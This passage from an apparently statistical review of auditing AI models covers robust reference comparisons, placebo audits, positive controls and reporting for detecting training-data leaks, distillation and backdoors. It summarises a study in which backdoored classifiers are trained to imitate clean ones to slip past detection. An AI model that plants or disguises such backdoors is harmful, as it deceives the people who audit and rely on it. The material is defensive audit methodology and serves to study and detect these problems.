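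The other option is a mixture model with an outlier component, much like Huber's model. Each reference is good with probability 1 − π and bad with probability π, and the bad ones have a much larger spread. Suppose good contrasts have a standard deviation of 0.013 around 0.0575, bad ones have a standard deviation of 0.060, and π is one in six. The model then gives reference 5 a 99% chance of being bad and reference 3 a chance of about 6%. These probabilities can help auditors choose which training histories to examine more closely. But they describe only how unusual each contrast is, and they depend on the two spreads and π, which six references are far too few to estimate.

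With this model, the auditor must also decide whether a clean suspect could come from the outlier component. If so, the prediction interval is wide and the suspect will probably pass. If not, the interval is narrow and the auditor will flag the suspect.

### A backdoor audit that uses a median score

Calibration is easier when the auditor can train models of known status. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer. It orders an image classifier from a company that trains models for clients, and specifies the data and training recipe. The authority then checks whether the company has added a semantic backdoor, which makes the model assign an unrelated kind of natural image to a chosen class. In one example, a poisoned model labels fruit and vegetables as horses.

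The authority trains 14 clean models with the same recipe and 14 that it poisons itself, using different backdoors. A suspect's score is its median distance from the clean models:

score = median of d(suspect, clean model j).

The distance d depends on how differently two models respond to the same images. The authority sets the cutoff that best separates its own clean and poisoned models, so it doesn't need a normal table or an estimate of the spread.

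Berta and colleagues tested the method by treating each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect. Using ordinary test images, they classified either 26 or all 28 models correctly in each of six main experiments, which covered two data sets and three kinds of training. Existing backdoor detectors did much worse, and several were no better than guessing. Adding models beyond a small pool brought little improvement.

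These results are less conclusive than a perfect score suggests, because zero false alarms on 14 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 19%. Berta and colleagues also chose their distance measure after comparing 100 combinations of settings, partly on the same pools. A harder test included companies that trained a poisoned model to imitate a clean one on ordinary images. Accuracy fell to about 70% with ordinary test images and a pool of 28 models. It was 84% with images generated from the suspect to bring out unusual behaviour, and 86% when the pool grew to 180 models.

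The experiments provide little evidence about contaminated references. The authority trained every clean model itself, so the median protected the score against an odd training run, not a reference with a hidden backdoor. Mismatch between the references and the suspect model also remains a problem. Berta and colleagues warn that a company could fail the audit without having added a backdoor if it saved money by training for fewer rounds than agreed. They estimate that the audit costs about a hundred times as much as training one model, though the authority can reuse the reference pool as long as the task stays secret.

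### Panels of model judges

Acharya and colleagues tested robust averaging when language models produce the bad data. Developers often have several models judge an answer and then average their scores. If a share α of the scores is bad, the mean shifts by α times the average error of the bad scores, and adding judges doesn't reduce this shift. Bad scores are common enough to matter. In one multilingual data set, the smallest judge gave unreadable output on 33% of the samples, which the software recorded as zero.

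RoPoLL instead uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. If each judge gives one score, this is the ordinary median. If each gives several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness, it can discount a judge whose scores look normal individually but are unusual in combination. An auditor who scores models on several kinds of text could also use it this way.

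Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three from 13 open models and replaced some of their scores with bad ones. When they set 30% of the scores to random combinations of the lowest and highest marks, one panel had a typical error of 1.18 with RoPoLL and about 1.45 with the mean, on a scale from 0 to 4. Without bad scores, RoPoLL's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's. The mean also did slightly better when the added errors were random and unbiased.

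RoPoLL's largest improvement over the mean came when 40% of the scores were replaced by wildly wrong values. Its typical error was 9.2, compared with about 4,951 for the mean. That is about 540 times smaller, but still too large to be useful on a five-point scale. A panel of three can tolerate only one bad score before it passes its breakdown point, and at a 40% rate two or more are bad in 35% of cases.

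The experiments corrupted each judge's scores separately, which is the easy case for a median. The judges' real scores had average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71, and Acharya and colleagues calculate that three judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

### Majority or plurality

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem in Mendelian randomization, which uses genetic variants to estimate how a trait such as cholesterol affects heart disease. Each variant that raises cholesterol gives its own estimate. A variant is invalid if it also affects the disease by another route, much as a mismatched reference differs from the suspect for an unrelated reason.

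Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016) proposed a weighted median, which gives precise estimates more weight, in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*. It works only if valid variants carry more than half of the weight. They simulated 25 variants with no true effect and gave all the invalid ones errors in the same direction. The table shows how often each method wrongly found an effect at the 5% level.

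| Chance that a variant is invalid | Weighted mean, 10,000 people | Weighted median, 10,000 people | Weighted mean, 20,000 people | Weighted median, 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 4.9% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 10.7% | 42.9% | 11.9% |
| 30% | 62.7% | 21.8% | 70.4% | 25.4% |

The median does much better than the mean, but its false-positive rate is over 20% even when well under half the variants are invalid. Doubling the number of people raises this rate slightly when the invalid share is higher. Bowden and colleagues explain the bias with an example of ten variants, four of which are invalid and give estimates that are too high. The median of all ten averages the fifth and sixth lowest estimates, whereas the median of the six valid variants averages the third and fourth.

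Using more probes doesn't eliminate this bias in an audit, because clean references have different true scores and the third and fifth contrasts therefore remain different. In genetics, the bias disappears with unlimited data because all the valid variants estimate the same effect and their estimates converge.

Bowden and colleagues also tried giving outlying variants less weight, which helped when few variants were invalid. When 30% were invalid, with 20,000 people, it raised the false-positive rate from 25.4% to 35.9%, because the invalid variants gave similar estimates and the method sometimes reduced the weight of the valid ones instead.

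Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, replaced the majority assumption with a plurality assumption, which requires only that the largest group of agreeing variants be valid. Their method smooths the estimates into a curve and takes its highest point, the mode. With eight variants, two valid ones are enough if the six invalid ones all err by different amounts. If three of the six err by the same amount, the method returns the wrong value.

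In simulations with 30 variants, half of them invalid, the weighted median wrongly found an effect in 79.6% of runs, compared with 13.0% for the unweighted mode. With 60% of variants invalid, the mode's rate rose to 62.6%. The mode also had less power. In one setting with all variants valid and a real effect, it detected the effect in 59% of simulations, compared with 95% for the weighted median. Before scoring, the user must also choose how much to smooth the curve.

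For the six invented references, the mode is about 0.057 with Hartwig and colleagues' default smoothing, almost the same as the median. The choice between mode and median matters when bad references outnumber good ones. The mode could then still work if the references are bad for unrelated reasons, such as one being old and another being specialised for medicine. It doesn't protect against references that share a source of contamination, because they tend to agree. It may even favour them, since models from one lineage usually agree more closely than clean models from several.

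### When one lineage forms the majority

Suppose four of the six references learned the suspected property from the outputs of the same teacher. Their contrasts with a guilty suspect are −0.003, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006. The other two references are clean, come from separate lineages, and have contrasts of 0.058 and 0.062.

The median of the six is 0.005 and the robust z-value is 0.6, so the audit clears the suspect. The mode also lies among the four contaminated references. An auditor who removed the outliers would delete the only two good references. A majority of mismatched siblings would cause the opposite error, making a clean suspect look guilty.

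The auditor can fix this by averaging within lineages, as recommended earlier, and then taking the median across them. The four siblings become a single value of 0.002, and the median of 0.002, 0.058 and 0.062 is 0.058. The auditor now assumes that most lineages are good, instead of most references. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* similarly distinguishes between trusting half of the variants and trusting half of the weight, and finds neither assumption clearly more plausible. In an audit, shared training is a reason to prefer the assumption about lineages.

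Suppose each of the three lineages has an independent 10% chance of contamination. The plain median of the six reference models fails whenever the large lineage is contaminated, which happens 10% of the time. The median across lineages fails only when at least two of the three are contaminated, which happens 2.8% of the time.

The drawback is a much smaller sample. With three lineages, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/4. The t-test on the three values gives t = 1.05, below the 2.92 needed for a flag at the 5% level. The robust z-value is 9.8, but it is that high only because the two clean references happen to be 0.004 apart. With three clean lineages and normal scores, a clean suspect would get a robust z-value at least this high just over 5% of the time.

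Grouping references by lineage can correct the estimate and still leave the auditor unable to support an accusation. Two lineages are not enough even for the estimate, because their median is their average, and one bad lineage can move it any distance. The median can tolerate b bad lineages only if there are at least 2b + 1 in total, the same majority condition that limits a u-of-K rule. For example, an auditor who wants to tolerate two bad lineages needs at least five.

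## Testing the procedure on models of known status and reporting the result

Every rule for combining references rests on assumptions that the suspect's own contrasts can't test, but the auditor can run the whole procedure on models whose status is already clear. Placebo audits use clean models to measure how often the procedure raises false alarms. Positive controls use models deliberately given the property to measure the procedure's power. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that a claim about training data is convincing only if the test has a low false-positive rate, so the claimant has to know how the test behaves on models that never saw the data.

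### Placebo audits

The auditor treats each reference in turn as the suspect, runs the full procedure against the remaining references, and counts the flags. This test needs only the references' scores, so the auditor can do it before scoring the real suspect.

We can work out the results for the invented data from the six contrasts. References 1 and 5 have contrasts of 0.060 and 0.004, so reference 5 scores 0.056 higher. If all the models are equally noisy, each new contrast again has a standard error of 0.012. The u-of-K rule now uses u = 3, the only safe value when up to two of five references could be bad.

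| Reference treated as the suspect | Lowest contrast | Median contrast | Highest contrast | Rules that flag it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.056 | −0.005 | 0.080 | any-reference |
| 2 | −0.051 | 0.005 | 0.085 | any-reference |
| 3 | −0.066 | −0.015 | 0.070 | any-reference |
| 4 | −0.048 | 0.008 | 0.088 | any-reference |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.136 | any-reference, 3-of-5, all-references |
| 6 | −0.136 | −0.085 | −0.070 | none |

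The any-reference rule flags five of the six, so it is useless with these references. The t-test flags none, although reference 5 comes close with a p-value of 0.08.

Reference 5 is contaminated, so flagging it is the correct result. But a clean reference that scored high for other reasons would be flagged too. The flag is therefore a reason to recheck reference 5's training history, and the auditor should exclude the model only if that history confirms the exposure. Otherwise the model stays in the audit and the flag counts as a false alarm. Reference 6 scores far below every other model, which suggests a mismatch.

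Some rules largely fix the number of flags in advance. The all-references rule can flag at most one placebo, because two models cannot each score above the other. With unlimited probes, it always flags exactly one, even if every reference is clean, and the any-reference rule always flags all but the lowest-scoring placebo. For these rules, the size of a lead is more informative than the number of flags.

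For other rules, six placebo runs can reveal a gross fault but can't confirm a 5% false-alarm rate. If the rate were 5% and the runs were independent, two or more flags would occur only 3% of the time, so two flags are a serious warning. But a procedure with a 20% false-alarm rate would produce that many only about a third of the time. Even no flags in six runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor would need to test 59 clean models and get no flags. Placebo runs reuse the same models, so they carry less information than these figures suggest.

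*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for a backdoor's trigger by comparing a suspect's weight changes with those of clean fine-tuned models. The method flagged two of six clean models because their training recipe differed from that of the references. After Khilar rescaled every model's weight changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. Six clean models were enough to reveal the fault and provide good evidence that the correction helped, but they are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

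When a placebo suspect has siblings among the references, the auditor should remove those siblings for that run. Otherwise the placebo will have close matches that a real suspect from a new lineage would lack, and the procedure will look safer than it is.

### Positive controls

To make a positive control, the auditor trains a copy of a clean reference on the candidate texts and audits the copy. Suppose the auditor does this for references 1 to 4 in turn, and the training raises each score by 0.060. The all-references rule misses all four copies because none scores significantly above reference 5. The t-test also misses all four because references 5 and 6 inflate the spread. The 3-of-5 rule catches all four. None of the three rules flagged references 1 to 4 in the placebo runs, so placebo runs alone would not have shown that two of the rules had almost no power.

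The auditor should make positive controls with several levels of exposure, including the weakest that would matter. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) counted exactly how often sentences appeared in public training data. For a small OLMo 2 model, likelihood alone gave an AUC of 0.83 on famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies. On ordinary sentences from novels, the AUC was only 0.60, and it did not rise as the number of copies increased from 1 to 999. An auditor who used only famous lines as positive controls would greatly overestimate the test's power on ordinary text.

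Power also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues inserted benchmark items into a small model's training data in several forms and repeated the experiment with five training seeds. On a scale standardised to the clean model, exact copies shifted the scores by 1.01, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. Answers without the questions had no detectable effect.

*Hubble* (2025) provides ready-made positive controls. It includes pairs of open models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text plus inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. Other models in the suite received the insertions at different stages of training and could forget text that did not appear again later. A copy fine-tuned just before the audit may therefore be easier to detect than a suspect that saw the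 texts early in pretraining.

The auditor also has to check that the training worked. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, fine-tuned a small model on 100 multiple-choice science questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell by 18 points. The training examples ended with a letter, such as "Answer: A", but the scoring compared the likelihoods of the full answer texts. Training loss had fallen as expected, so only an accuracy check they had specified in advance revealed the failure. When they trained on the answer texts instead, accuracy rose by 49 points relative to questions left out of training. The same fine-tuning without leaked questions produced an apparent effect of at most 2 points.

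### References trained with and without the data

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, built models of known status into the detection method itself. The method needs only a suspect's text answers, and it works in four steps:

1. Choose five open models that did not train on the data set, judging by release dates or published lists of training data.
2. Fine-tune a copy of each on the data set, giving five pairs of models.
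3. Keep only the questions for which fine-tuning moved all five models' answers clearly closer to the data set's own answers.
4. For each remaining question, check whether the suspect's answer is clearly closer to the fine-tuned model's answer than to the original model's in all five pairs. If this is true for more than half of the questions, conclude that the suspect trained on the data set.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four data sets, each with 20 models that had trained on the data and 20 that had not. It was correct in all 160 cases. When they skipped step 3 and used every question, the method classified all 160 as clean, so it missed every model that had trained on the data. They would not have seen this failure if they had tested only clean models, because the method would have had a perfect score.

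In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues used clean suspects trained on similar data. They split each data set in half and trained the references on one half and the suspects on the other. Of the 20 public models in each test, the method wrongly flagged two for one data set, three for another and none for the remaining two. These errors are more relevant to a real dispute than the perfect score, because an accused developer will often have used similar training data.

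Adding a second pair for each of the five base models corrected one error on each of the two data sets, and adding two more base models corrected another. But a question passed the filter only if every pair agreed, so adding pairs left fewer questions, often fewer than 50 with 14 pairs. The all-references rule usually adds protection but reduces power, and here it did so at the level of individual questions.

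Zhou and colleagues also measured power on suspects trained on random subsets of the data, with ten suspects per data set. When the suspects were trained on 75% of the data, the method missed one on each of two data sets. At 50%, it missed some on all four data sets, including three of ten on two of them.

### How unchecked audits fail

Zarzecki and colleagues tested 25 models with their three detection methods, which were right in only 201 of 335 evaluations. The researchers traced the failures mainly to differences between the candidate and comparison texts and to benchmarks that were too small for the methods.

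LLM Dataset Inference compares possible training texts with unseen texts. When both came from the same source, it was correct in 28 of 32 tests. But it wrongly reported that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of the MMLU and DROP benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that those questions differed in difficulty or style from the test questions used for comparison. Nik Khah found a similar effect when changing only the comparison texts for the famous lines. The AUC was 0.83 with the famous lines themselves with a word changed, and 0.94 with newly composed prose.

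Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a model to write the comparison texts, which takes a lot of data. With 2,000 documents from each source, it was correct in 12 of 32 tests. Always answering "not trained" would have been correct in 16. It was correct in 23 when the text generator had trained on nearly the full collections. The remaining method, CoDeC, checks whether showing a model other examples from the same data set makes its predictions worse. It flagged every collection in these tests, including those the models had never seen. An auditor who ran each method a few times on data of known status would have found these failures before a real audit.

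Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, checked a popular test in this way. In the test, a model sees the start of a benchmark problem and tries to reproduce the rest. The placebo items were 30 competition problems newer than all seven models under test. The models gave exact completions in 6.2% of cases when they saw 80% of a problem, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left, and in no cases when they saw 60% or less.

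Anand also used models from other families as references. A looser test, based on word overlap, flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22.6% of the problems in an older benchmark. When Anand counted a flag only if the median overlap for other families was low, the rate fell to 11.4%, and no model outside the Qwen2.5 family exceeded 1.6%. Two models fine-tuned from related Qwen bases also had almost no flags left, although other researchers had found that one of those bases could complete 54.6% of the problems exactly. Anand therefore advises treating a negative result as weak evidence.

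### Control questions that were never public

Opoku and Banahene's CleanScore method tests a model on each public benchmark question in its original wording and in two new wordings with the same answer. Higher accuracy on the original suggests that the model has seen it, but a new wording could also be harder. To measure that effect, Opoku and Banahene wrote 60 mathematics and 40 science questions that had never been public and reworded them in the same way.

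Their claim rule requires two confidence intervals to exclude zero. The first is for the accuracy gap on the public questions. The second is for that gap minus the gap on the private questions, after a further allowance of 2 percentage points for differences between the two sets. The rule flagged none of five open models on either of two benchmarks.

Those negative results are weak evidence. When Opoku and Banahene planted a ten-point advantage in simulations, the full rule flagged only 5% of mathematics audits and 11% of science audits, while the first condition alone flagged 96% and 100%. With no advantage planted, the full rule flagged at most 0.4% of audits. Most of the lost power came from the small private sets. With 800 public and 200 private questions, detection of a ten-point advantage would rise to 58% in mathematics and 87% in science.

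The simulations assume that a leak produces a gap between the two wordings, but the positive controls cast doubt on this. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 mathematics questions into each of four small models and repeated the training with four seeds. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on wordings the models had never seen, so the audit could measure only the 6-point difference. One model gained 18 points on the leaked wording but showed a slightly negative gap. Because the leak also raises scores on reworded questions, they act much like a contaminated reference.

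### What a negative result rules out

Shihab and colleagues turn "no evidence" into a statement about how much of a benchmark could have leaked without detection. They first measure how well a score separates seen texts from clean ones:

e = (mean score of seen texts − mean score of clean texts) / standard deviation of clean scores.

With m probes, a test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a leaked share of about

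2.49 / (e × √m).

In the invented audit, the per-probe differences have a standard deviation of 0.24. If training on a text raises its contrast by 0.060, e is 0.25, and with 400 probes the smallest detectable share is 2.49 / (0.25 × 20), or about 50%. A negative result against one clean reference is therefore weak evidence against the suspect having trained on a third of the collection. Even at a 50% share, the test would miss one suspect in five, and 95% power would require a share of about 66%.

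When Shihab and colleagues used this formula to plan nine small audits with 80% power, the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Simulation worked better. They repeatedly drew scores from texts of known status and ran the real test on them, adding probes until the power reached 80%. This gave between 78.5% and 92% power in eight cases. In the ninth, the simulation never reached 80%, so the planner gave no recommended number of probes.

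These calculations are only as good as the texts of known status. Shihab and colleagues require, among other checks, that a classifier without access to the model be unable to tell the seen texts from the clean ones. Six of their early comparisons failed this check, with an AUC of 0.95. An outside auditor of a closed model usually has no texts that the suspect is known to have seen, so the auditor has to estimate e from positive controls in other models.

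A negative result can also come from a broken tool. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the training data, because a search returns zero both when it fails and when the text is absent. An auditor can likewise include a positive control in every run.

### Testing many texts, suspects or teachers

The all-references rule needs no correction for the number of references, but an auditor who tests many suspects still needs to correct for the number of suspects. An auditor who tests 20 clean suspects at the 5% level will falsely accuse one of them on average. The auditor should first combine the references into one p-value per suspect, then correct across suspects.

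When each flag is a public accusation, the auditor should control the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false accusation. With 20 suspects, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The invented suspect meets this threshold under the 4-of-6 rule, with a p-value of 0.0000069. A rank test would need at least 399 references to reach 0.0025.

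When the output is a list of documents for further investigation, the auditor can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries. At a 10% rate, a list of 50 documents would contain about five errors, which may be acceptable if someone will examine each document. The auditor shouldn't present any single document on the list as proven.

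An auditor who tests ten alleged teachers and reports the one with the smallest p-value has likewise run ten tests. A method that instead uses a threshold for the winning margin needs one derived from similar teachers, because thresholds transfer poorly in distillation audits.

Opoku and Banahene applied another detector to ten combinations of model and benchmark, and it flagged one, with a p-value of 0.017. That result would not have been significant under a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to 0.005. They acknowledged that they had not specified a correction in advance.

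One bad reference model can produce false flags on several suspects at once, and correcting for the number of suspects does not remove that error. Flags that depend on the same reference therefore do not independently confirm one another.

### What to report

A reader should be able to repeat the verdict and see which assumptions it needs. The report should include:

- the claim, with its null hypothesis and the number of suspects, texts or teachers tested;
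- the references, their lineages and what the auditor knows about their training;
- the exclusions made before scoring, with dates and reasons;
- the rule, with its u or trimming share and any margin, cutoff or correction;
- every individual contrast and its standard error;
- the p-value for each u;
- the placebo results, and the positive controls caught at each strength;
- the number of bad references at which the verdict flips.

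For an accusation, the last item is the smallest number of mismatched references that could explain the results if the suspect were clean. In the invented data, this number is five, because the suspect differs significantly from at least five of the six. The auditor should also count lineages. If references 1 to 4 share a base model, two mismatched lineages would be enough to explain the results.

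For a decision not to flag the suspect, the number is how many references the auditor would have to exclude to reverse the decision. It is one under the all-references rule, because excluding reference 5 produces a flag. For the t-test it is two, because the test flags the suspect only if the auditor excludes both references 5 and 6.

Most common faults leave a recognisable pattern in these figures.

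| Fault | Pattern in the report |
|---|---|
| One contaminated reference | One contrast is near zero. The p-value is tiny for u = K − 1 but large for u = K. The placebo audit may flag that reference. |
| One badly mismatched reference | One contrast is much larger than the rest. If the suspect is clean, only u = 1 is significant. As a placebo, the reference scores far below the others. |
| One dominant lineage | The contrasts cluster by lineage, and one bad lineage can flip the verdict. |
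| Unsuitable comparison texts | The procedure flags clean models on texts they never saw. |
| Too few probes | The standard errors are large, and the audit misses even strong positive controls. |
| Exclusions after scoring | The exclusion dates are late, and restoring one reference changes the verdict. |
| All references mismatched in the same direction | Every contrast is positive and every u is significant, but the placebo results look normal. |

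The last pattern is the most dangerous because a guilty suspect with six good references produces it too. If the references are all a year older than the suspect, for example, they may resemble one another closely and pass every placebo test. The auditor can check for this by testing the newest reference against the older ones as if it were the suspect, and by scoring the real suspect on neutral collections of similar text. If the suspect stands out just as much on those collections, the contrasts probably reflect ordinary progress.
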